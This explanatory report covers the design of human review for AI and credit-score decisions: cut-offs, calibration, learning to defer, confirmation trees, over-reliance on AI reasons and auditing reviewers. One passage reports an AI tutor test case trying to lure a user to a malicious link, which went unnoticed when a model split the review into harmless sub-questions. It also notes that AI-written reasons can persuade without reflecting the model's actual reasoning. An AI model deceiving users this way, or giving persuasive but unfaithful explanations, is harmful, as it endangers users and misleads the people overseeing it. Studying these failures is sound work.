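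The best arrangement beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and a probability near 50% gives them little information anyway. When the cases were divided, participants also spent about 55% less time per statement than when they judged every statement with the AI's probability in view, counting automated statements as taking no time.

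### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants' accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if they had given their own evidence the right weight, but by only 0.1 if they had given the AI's probability the right weight.

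Professionals may make different mistakes. An earlier study, also led by Agarwal, found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. An organisation would want to know which of these problems its reviewers have before designing any training.

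Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. This did only modest damage. The chance that participants' own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by less than three percentage points, even on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where the fall was largest. If effort had fallen much more sharply, hiding some of the AI's probabilities might have worked better than showing them.

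### What a better model changes

Because the AI in the experiment dates from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for 5,000 statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and gave it internet access. They combined the new model's probabilities with the V(x) they had already measured, without testing any new people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
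| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still review about one case in seven, but they would barely improve overall accuracy, because most of those cases lie near the cut-offs, where a person is only slightly more likely than the AI to be right. Even this small gain depends on people doing as well on the new model's uncertain cases as they did on the old model's. They may do worse, because the statements a better model is still uncertain about are probably harder for people too.

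The new model may also be better than its score suggests. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

Human review of supplier or credit scores may still help despite these results. The participants were amateurs checking politically neutral facts, and most of what they knew beyond the AI's answer came from a web search. A purchasing manager who visits factories may have a much higher V(x). Her organisation would have to measure it with its own staff and score, using outcomes that arrive late and only for the suppliers it kept.

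V(x) is also an average over all cases with the same probability, so a rule based on it would still automatically approve a firm with a grade of 2 whose factory had just burned down. Staff need a way to take a case out of automatic processing when they learn something like that.

### When a review is worth its cost

The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the cost of human time. To account for both, suppose the score recommends accepting a supplier that has a probability p of failing. Signing a supplier that fails costs L, rejecting a sound one costs M, and a review costs R. As in the break-even condition for accuracy, the reviewer corrects a share c of wrong recommendations and overturns a share o of right ones.

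Without review, the expected loss is p·L. With review, it is p·(1 − c)·L + (1 − p)·o·M + R. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

p·c·L − (1 − p)·o·M > R

The first term is the expected loss that the reviewer prevents, and the second is the expected loss that her own mistakes cause.

Suppose a purchasing department accepts suppliers with grades 1 to 6. In Dun & Bradstreet's 2013 figures, firms with grade 6 had about a 12% chance of failing, compared with about 5% on average for grades 1 to 5. Suppose also that a failed supplier costs $20,000, rejecting a sound one costs $5,000 and a review costs $400. The manager who reviews suppliers is assumed to catch 40% of failures and wrongly reject 4% of sound firms.

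| | Grade 6 | Grades 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $960 | $400 |
| Expected loss from her mistakes | $176 | $190 |
| Net benefit before the cost of review | $784 | $210 |
| Worth $400? | Yes | No |

With these costs, review is worth its cost whenever the chance of failure is above about 7%. The cut-offs from the fact-checking experiment would have left a firm with a 12% chance of failure to the AI, because accepting such a firm is right 88% of the time. If the supplier makes a part that nobody else sells and its failure would cost $200,000, the break-even chance drops below 1%, and almost every such supplier is worth reviewing. The example assumes that the manager is equally good at spotting failures in every grade. This is optimistic, since a failing firm with a good grade probably looks sound to her as well.

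Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simpler version of this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If a reviewed item still has a fixed chance r of being wrong, review is worthwhile only when the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − R/L, where R is the cost of reviewing an item and L is the loss from an error. No single confidence cut-off therefore suits every case, because a misread payment total costs more than a misspelt description.

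Lonkar also assumes that people have time to review only a limited share of cases. If more reviews are worthwhile than staff can handle, and each takes about the same time, staff should start with those that have the largest net benefit. Adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated systems that accept cases scoring above one cut-off, reject those below another and send those in between to people. Beyond a certain point, widening the middle band took more human time but hardly improved accuracy.

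### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have also trained models to choose which cases a person should review, an approach called learning to defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to work in 2016 by Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri, who trained a predictor together with a function that determines when to withhold the predictor's answer. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues added the human expert's decisions, so that training penalises the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. The AI can therefore keep a difficult case if the expert would probably do worse. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later versions that choose among several experts or adapt to new ones.

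Most of these methods assume that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the other cases in her queue. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (*Too Much of the Same*, 2026) tested this by having 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The pictures came from those that a learning-to-defer method had left for a person to judge. Participants were right about 75% of the time when the two types were evenly mixed, but only 65–66% of the time when nine in ten pictures were of one type.

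The extra errors were on the common type. Participants correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, but only 62% when almost all the galaxies were smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Their analysis of this was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs who received no feedback. Still, review queues could well be lopsided. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer diagnosis made up about 3% of the training images, methods that referred a tenth of all images for review referred 38–48% of the rare ones. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might help, though the galaxy study did not test this.

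### Supplier bids that get a different score each time

A generative AI model that assesses a supplier's proposal may not produce a calibrated probability. An organisation can instead have the model score the same proposal several times, since the spread of the scores gives some indication of how uncertain the judgement is.

Finnegan McKinley, Anne Dohmen and Vincent Castillo studied this spread in *Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Logistics*. According to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, they had three models (OpenAI o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) score 123 proposals for 31 complex IT projects run by the State of Ohio in 2023 and 2024. They compared the models' scores with those of experienced procurement staff.

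The models' scores were fairly consistent, and fairly close to the staff's, on whether a bid met basic requirements such as certifications and mandatory specifications. The scores varied much more on innovation, past experience and plans for carrying out the work, where bidders tried to stand out. The same proposal could get a noticeably different score when scored again with the same instructions. Supply Chain Now recommends using AI to screen bids for compliance and having an expert review proposals whose scores are volatile.

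This is a sensible way to allocate attention, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study compared the models' scores with human scores, not with how the contracts turned out, so it can't show that the experts chose better suppliers. Volatile scores show where the AI is unreliable, but review helps only if people judge those proposals better than the AI does, and they may disagree with each other about innovation as much as the models do. The three models are also well behind those of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

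### Errors that look certain

All of these methods send uncertain cases to people, so they miss errors that the AI makes with confidence. Repeating the question doesn't always reveal these errors. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, finds that some may be stable, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer despite small changes.

Confidence that is too high overall is easier to deal with. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 62%, but it succeeded about 10% of the time. Even so, it tended to give higher estimates for the problems it went on to solve. An organisation can correct numbers like these by grouping past cases by stated confidence and replacing each figure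 with the share of its group that turned out right. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o in much this way.

The correction can't help if confidence is unrelated to being right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six leading models was either unrelated to whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. For those models, sending the least confident answers to people would work no better than choosing answers at random.

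A more accurate model doesn't always give better estimates of whether its answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and compared each model's stated probability of being right with whether it was. The most accurate model did not give the best probabilities. Five models scored worse than someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated a 25% chance of being right. The models date from before mid-2026, and the questions were deliberately awkward, with some asking for details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a novel.

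Those results concern the confidence a chatbot states when asked. The probabilities in a supplier failure score are based on the records of thousands of firms, so they are more likely to be calibrated, at least while conditions stay the same.

### When conditions change

A cut-off that worked last year can stop working after a recession, because firms with grade 4 may start failing as often as those with grade 6 used to. Learning-to-defer methods can also stop working when conditions change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes fixed conditions and notes that changes in how experts behave would need a different model.

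Less dramatic changes matter too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. All six were less accurate, by between four and 18 percentage points, when they had to find the relevant files in a full folder than when they received only those files. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, also reports that the models stated much the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and warns that some conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. A company that sets its cut-off for human review using tidy test files may automate far too many decisions once the system has to search its real archive.

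Selective automation can also hide the problem, because people no longer look at the high-confidence cases. Having people review a random sample of these automated cases gives the organisation a chance to find errors among them and keeps its estimate of V(x) up to date. But if reviewers check 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 cases without an error. It takes more if many of them come from the same supplier, since one misread invoice template can cause the same error repeatedly.

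### When a person has to make every decision

Sometimes the law or an organisation's own policy requires a person to decide, even where automation would be more accurate. When a person had to decide every case in the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement was to show them the AI's probability each time, which raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A three-level signal ("likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true") did just as well, although participants saw each level as a percentage. A buyer may therefore lose little accuracy if a screen shows three risk bands instead of an exact probability.

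Requiring a person to decide may reduce accuracy more as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that people who saw GPT-4o's probability on every statement would be slightly more accurate than the model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would be more than three points less accurate than the model alone, because they would overrule too many right answers. This calculation again assumes that people respond to the new model as they did to the old one.

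Agarwal and colleagues also consider exaggerating the AI's probabilities, for example by showing 95% when the true figure is 85%, because people tend to discount them. They warn that the benefit may wear off as people learn that the numbers are not calibrated. A reviewer who knew this would also have good reason to discount accurate figures.

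## How to set up a review and test whether it works

Once an organisation has chosen which cases a person will review, it has to decide what the reviewer sees and when. It might show the score straight away or only after the reviewer has made their own judgement, and it might also show the evidence behind the score or a written reason for it. These choices affect which errors the reviewer catches and which new ones they make.

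### Judging before seeing the score

One option is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded her own decision, so that the score can't anchor her initial judgement. The purchasing manager reads the gasket maker's accounts and enters "accept" or "reject". She then sees the score and may change her decision.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors and online participants who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more mistakes in tutoring decisions than those who saw no suggestion. On questions the AI got wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66% of the time, and online participants 76%. But the comparison group never saw a suggestion, so this doesn't show what happens when people judge first and see the score afterwards. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues comes closer to testing that. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence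 that requiring people to make a first decision can reduce over-reliance.

The drawback of judging first is that people tend to defend an answer they have already given. In four of the seven medical studies described earlier, clinicians who committed to an answer first then rejected many correct AI answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 reasoning puzzles on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident, though the analysis covers only 27 people. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible if it is a good guide to accuracy, but an overconfident reviewer will reject good advice. Judging first is therefore more likely to help when the reviewer is at least as accurate as the score than when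 the score is much more accurate.

If a manager records her decision both before and after seeing the AI's score, the organisation has a better record of the review. As Raees and Papangelis set out, the first decision, the AI's recommendation and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. When the manager rejects a sound supplier, the organisation can then see whether she changed a correct decision after seeing the score or had been wrong from the start.

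### Keeping the two judgements apart

An organisation can go further and never show the reviewer the AI's answer. In a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If they agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and breaks the tie.

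Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all of them make errors independently. Then:

accuracy = h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With managers who are right 80% of the time and a score that is right 85% of the time, the accuracy is 0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136, or 91.2%. Out of 1,000 suppliers, the department gets 62 more right than it would with the score alone, and 290 of the 1,000 need a second manager.

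Real errors are rarely independent. In the earlier example where the manager and the score mostly made the same mistakes, they disagreed about 130 suppliers, and the score was right about 90 of them. To improve on the score, a second manager would have to be right about more than 69% of the disagreements, compared with 59% if errors were independent. She might well not manage this, because a colleague who reads the same accounts with the same training will tend to repeat the first manager's mistakes. Nobody would recheck the 110 suppliers that the first manager and the score both got wrong.

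Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

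The gain came from how each arrangement handled disagreements:

| | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend. Per 1,000 cases, these figures imply that the tree gets about 78 more decisions right in the first row and 43 fewer in the second. (The net gain of 35 is a little below the pooled estimate, which comes from a separate statistical model.)

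The tree is worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the job many organisations give their reviewers. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people advised by the AI. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A department that employs reviewers mainly to prevent a few disastrous errors might reasonably prefer the usual arrangement, in which people decide with the AI's advice.

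Berger and colleagues only simulated the tree, by pairing judgements that people had already made. A real tie-breaker would know that she sees only disputed cases, which might change how she judges them. The tree also used more labour, since it needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. And even where it beats advised people, it can do worse than the AI alone. In one set of hotel reviews, the AI identified fakes with 87% accuracy and people with 51%. The formula gives the tree about 69% there, so it would be better to accept the AI's answers.

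The tree's results depend heavily on who breaks ties. When the tie-breaker was one of the most accurate people, the least accurate third of reviewers did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice, and the most accurate third did nearly six points better. With a weak tie-breaker, everyone did slightly worse in the tree than with advice. A purchasing department could let junior buyers make the first judgement and have its most accurate buyer settle disputes.

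The tree may even save work for an organisation that already has several people vote on each case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds it up to ten points more accurate than a majority vote among people, with 28–44% fewer human judgements.

Independent judgements can also be combined in larger groups. A team led by Nikolas Zöller simulated groups of doctors, AI models or both, using over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written medical cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but groups with several people and several models were the most accurate. Adding one AI model to a human group, or one person to a group of models, improved the result substantially.

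The questions were open-ended, with many possible diagnoses, which probably helped. Two wrong sources will seldom give the same wrong diagnosis, so agreement is a strong sign that both are right. When the only options are "accept" and "reject", two wrong answers always match, so the gain may be smaller for yes-or-no decisions about suppliers. The cases were also written summaries rather than patients, and the five AI models are from an older generation.

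### Showing evidence without a verdict

A reviewer can also use the AI's research without seeing its conclusion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 factual sentences that the company's chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

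The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical participant. But it was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers sent those to people. Groups of about 72 participants each saw different parts of its output.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
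|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. They did best when it was right, but much worse than unassisted participants when it was wrong. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The small improvement from 61.5% to 64.0% could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. A reviewer who sees only the quotations can reach a better conclusion.

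Two other formats made no measurable difference. One gave participants search results without selected quotations, and may have failed because there was too much to read. The other was a "debate", in which participants saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

The researchers then combined people's votes on the uncertain sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest. The combined verdicts were 89.3% accurate when people worked without help and 91.3% accurate when they saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The combined figures are probably a little optimistic because the team chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences. The people who saw the quotations had also had more practice by then.

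A display that helps new employees may hinder experienced ones. In a later round, after more practice, unassisted participants were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A screen for supplier scores could similarly show the manager the late payments, lawsuits and changes in the accounts that fed into the grade, but hide the grade until she has decided. None of these experiments tested that, and the supplier rating described earlier doesn't provide such a display.

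### Two answers, or a task in parts

Showing people two possible answers may not stop them from accepting the first one they see. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with questions that ranged from science and reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI assistants. On the 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, one group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

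Another group worked on questions that the AI had split into about nine parts each, on average. The AI answered the parts where its confidence was high, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results into a final answer.

| | Correct when the AI's main answer was right | Correct when the AI's main answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
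| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

With two suggestions, people were right on 38.3% of these questions, up from 28.4% without help and about the same as the AI alone. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions the AI had got right. When the AI's main answer was wrong, the gain was not statistically significant, and people still took its suggestion 61% of the time. People also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

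Splitting the question helped with questions that require several facts in a row, where people could look up each missing fact separately. They were right 55% of the time, against 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI. Splitting hurt on advanced science questions, where only one of 12 final answers was right, compared with half for people without help.

On the deception tasks, every final answer was wrong. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the review into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, so nobody checked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

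The numbers for each task are small, but the gardening example shows how a checklist can go wrong. A buyer can easily divide a supplier review into parts such as insurance, certificates and lawsuits. If nobody adds a check for falsified accounts, she may complete every part and miss the fraud. It would be safer for a person to write the list, and for the reviewer to make the final decision with the whole file in front of her.

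### When an explanation persuades too well

Explanations have had mixed results in helping people recognise wrong advice, and the large review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from them. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 work by Gagan Bansal and others, who found that explaining the case for and against an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more right answers. Explanations may work better with prompts that try to make people think before accepting advice, as Buçinca's team tried to do. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

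In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Raees and Papangelis give the example of a person who checks an AI-written email to her boss more carefully than an AI's reading of the mood of a tweet. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. That would explain why the law students in the debt experiment did well with links to the exact passages in a file.

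Jain and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI. They offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. These participants took longer over each sentence, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on its wrong verdicts just as much.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment on AI explanations that are persuasive but hard to check. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, and asked 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 health projects should go on to the next stage of a 2024 competition. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations from GPT-4, and the same recommendations with written reasons.

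Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether a project had a working prototype. The other two required judgement, such as whether the application was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners passed projects that GPT-4 had recommended rejecting.

| GPT-4's ground for rejection | Pass rate without AI | Change with a recommendation only | Change with a recommendation and reasons |
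|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 41% | −22.9 points | −19.6 points |
| Subjective | 76% | −20.3 points | −31.8 points |

When the AI gave reasons, screeners were not significantly more likely to follow it on factual grounds, such as whether there was a prototype, which they could check themselves. On subjective grounds, the reasons made screeners noticeably more likely to follow the AI, and the effect was as large for experts as for everyone else.

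This doesn't prove that the screeners were wrong to follow the AI, because there was no agreed correct answer. But outside judges later rated the projects, and the screeners who saw only recommendations chose better-rated projects than those who also saw reasons. That result comes from a supplementary analysis, so it is weaker than the main one, but it suggests that the reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI without improving their choices.

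A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. That reason may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a wrong recommendation can come with an equally convincing one. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and a manager finds its reasons convincing for 90% of its right recommendations and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing reason should then raise her confidence from 85% to just under 86%. If it makes her feel almost certain, she will stop looking for contrary evidence and accept more wrong recommendations.

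A written reason also gives a reviewer something to point to if the decision goes badly. On subjective questions, she can't easily show that the reason is false. Lane and colleagues found one sign that screeners resisted the AI's reasons. Among screeners who saw reasons for a rejection on factual grounds, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to override it. Closer reading may have revealed the AI's mistakes, or screeners who already disagreed may have been looking for support.

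### Training, time and authority

Reviewers presumably need training, time and the authority to disagree. Experiments have tested these less directly than they have tested displays, and the results give limited guidance.

Training can reduce one type of error but not another. After training, Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Marc Pinski and others as evidence that people work better with an AI after learning about its strengths and weaknesses. In Jain and colleagues' own experiments, every participant who saw AI output was also warned on screen that it could be misleading. Those who saw the full output still over-relied on it, so such a warning is not enough.

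Spending more time on a case doesn't guarantee better checking. Every type of AI output that Jain and colleagues tested slowed participants down, but most types didn't make them significantly more accurate. Participants in the bonus groups also took longer without relying less on the AI. The researchers didn't vary the time allowed for each case, so these results don't show what would happen if a manager doubled it.

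There is even less evidence on reviewers' authority to override scores. The Zurich participants were free to adjust predictions, and on average their changes made the predictions slightly worse. Hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated most of the families wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, perhaps because declining required a supervisor's approval or because those families had the highest displayed scores. A proper test would require approval for a random subset of overrides.

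### Auditing the reviewers

To find out whether its reviewers are any good, an organisation needs to test them on a sample of cases for which it knows, or can establish, the right answer. It can't tell from other people's experiments. The following procedure is based on reasoning from the evidence above, not on a trial of audits.

The organisation first draws a random sample of all the cases its reviewers handled, including those where they accepted the recommendation. If it examines only overrides or complaints, it will miss the wrong recommendations that nobody questioned. Where a later event can show whether a recommendation was right, the organisation waits for that event before judging the case. Missing outcomes are a problem here, as they are in bail and hiring, but sometimes they are easier to find. For example, an auditor can look up whether a rejected supplier later went bankrupt,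 even though the buyer had no reason to.

If no later event will show whether a recommendation was right, an experienced colleague judges the case again. She should see neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision, since the Greek teachers showed how strongly an existing mark can influence people. She will sometimes be wrong too. Suppose she audits 400 recommendations, of which 340 are right and 60 are wrong, and she misjudges 5% of each group. She will label 74 recommendations as wrong, but 17 of those will be right. For important decisions, it is worth having two auditors judge separately and then discuss the cases where they disagree.

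The auditor then calculates the two rates in the break-even condition: the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrected and the share of right ones that she overturned. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the same distinction in an experiment on product listings and calls the two outcomes "corrective override" and "detrimental override".

Suppose two buyers, Anna and Ben, each reviewed the same 400 suppliers, with 340 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones.

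| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 of 60 (50%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Right recommendations overturned | 10 of 340 (3%) | 34 of 340 (10%) |
| Total overrides | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Correct final decisions | 360 (90%) | 312 (78%) |

Anna and Ben each override one recommendation in ten, so a dashboard that tracks only overrides would show no difference between them. Yet Anna raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Ben lowers it to 78%. Three-quarters of Anna's overrides are right, and she needs only half to be right to keep accuracy at 85%. Ben is as likely to override a right recommendation as a wrong one, so he does no better than if he chose which suppliers to override at random.

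If the department told both buyers to override less, it would lose some of Anna's corrections. Telling Ben to override more would make things worse. He needs help recognising wrong recommendations or, failing that, an instruction to leave the score alone unless he has information the model lacks.

An audit of 400 cases is large enough to distinguish Anna's correction rate from Ben's, but not to detect much smaller differences. With only 60 wrong recommendations, Anna's true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%. Correction rates are harder to measure when the score is more accurate, because the sample contains fewer mistakes. If the score were 95% accurate, the sample would contain about 20 wrong recommendations, and with a measured rate of 50%, the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%.

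An organisation can test whether reviewers catch wrong scores by inserting known errors into the review queue. It is probably best to use past cases in which the score turned out to be wrong, with names and dates changed, because artificial mistakes, such as a missing decimal point, may be much easier to spot than real ones. Staff should know that the organisation does this, and the organisation has to remove the test cases before a decision takes effect.

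Inserted errors measure only how often reviewers correct that type of mistake, not how often they overturn correct recommendations or how accurate the score is. Inserting too many may also change the behaviour that the organisation wants to measure. In the galaxy experiment, people's accuracy depended on the mix of cases they saw, and a buyer who sees an inserted error every morning will probably check more carefully than one who sees a real error once a month. The organisation still needs a random sample of ordinary cases.

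### Testing over months of use

Even a careful trial can give the wrong answer if it is too short. In their first week with a score, buyers may check it closely because it is new. After six months they may accept it automatically, ignore it, or know when it tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

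They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a company compares four groups of buyers in month six:

| Group in month six | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the score | 80% |
| Sees the score for the first time | 86% |
| Has had the score from the start | 82% |
| Had the score until now, but works without it today | 77% |

The immediate effect is the benefit when people first see the score, here 86 − 80, or +6 points. The habituation effect is the change from having used the score before, here 82 − 86, or −4 points. They add up to the global effect of +2 points, which is what the company gains from long-term use. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the score with people who never had it, here 77 − 80, or −3 points, so the buyers have become worse at judging suppliers without it.

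A trial in the first week would measure something like the +6 and miss the rest. Conversely, a score that confuses people at first may become useful once they learn to read it, and a company that judged it after a week would wrongly abandon it.

Many trials show the score for a random half of each reviewer's cases and hide it for the other half, so that her decisions with and without it can be compared. But a reviewer who has grown used to the score brings her new habits to the cases without it, and those cases interrupt the habits she would form if she always saw the score. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically that if behaviour depends on past use, such a trial generally gives a biased estimate of the long-term effect of showing the score.

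One paper proposes an alternative that assigns reviewers, rather than individual cases, to work with or without the score. Some reviewers always have the score, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. At any point, the company can then compare new users, experienced users, people who have never had the score and people who have just lost it. The method is based on theory and simulations, and it needs many reviewers. The paper's illustration uses 20 people to cover just five periods.

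A purchasing department with eight buyers can't run that trial. It could still give the score to four buyers chosen at random, withhold it from the other four for six months, and audit both groups at the beginning and the end. With so few people the result would be rough, and it wouldn't separate the immediate effect from habituation. But it would show whether an early benefit had obviously disappeared.

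The two audit rates can help explain why. If buyers have started to accept everything, they will correct fewer wrong recommendations and overturn fewer right ones. If they have stopped paying attention to the score, they will overturn more right recommendations. Buyers who accept everything need a reason to check again, and judging some cases before the score appears may give them one. Buyers who ignore the score need to see how often it was right when they overrode it.

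## How ESG scores are made and where errors enter

An ESG score rates a company's environmental, social and governance performance, or the risks it faces in those areas. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 600 ESG ratings as of 2018. Ratings of the same company often differ widely.

Suppose a rater grades the gasket maker from the earlier examples, which publishes a sustainability report every year. The rater chooses which topics count, collects documents and news, extracts figures from them and fills in whatever is missing. It then scores each topic, weights the scores and adds them up to get a grade. AI can do part of each step, and an early mistake can carry through to the grade.

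### Choosing the topics

Raters don't agree on which topics belong in an ESG score. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six major raters using 2014 data. Each rater had between 38 and 282 indicators, and the researchers sorted all 709 into 64 categories. The six raters had only ten categories in common, including energy, water, and health and safety. Only three covered taxes, and only three covered lobbying. If the gasket maker avoided tax aggressively, half of these raters would have had no indicator for it.

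A company that builds its own score might ask a language model which topics matter, and the answer would probably lean towards the environment. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models' answers with those of investors in an earlier survey. Both groups rated how much each of eight topics matters to a company's long-term value, on a scale from 0 to 4. The models' average was 2.84, against 2.29 for the investors. The gap was largest on the environment. The models rated greenhouse gas emissions 3.41, against the investors' 2.50, but the two groups rated the treatment of suppliers almost equally (2.36 and 2.31). Emissions were the models' top priority, whereas investors ranked employee well-being first. Neither ranking is a mistake, but a company that adopted the models' list would be using priorities that nobody there had chosen.

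### Collecting reports and news

Raters already use AI to gather material. EcoVadis, which rates suppliers, scans millions of supplier websites a day for new commitments and performance data and combines the results with human assessment, according to BizClik Media's *EcoVadis Report*. *Beyond the ESG Data Tsunami*, a student essay by Jalet, describes a similar arrangement at SESAMm, where software searches the news for corporate scandals and analysts check what it finds.

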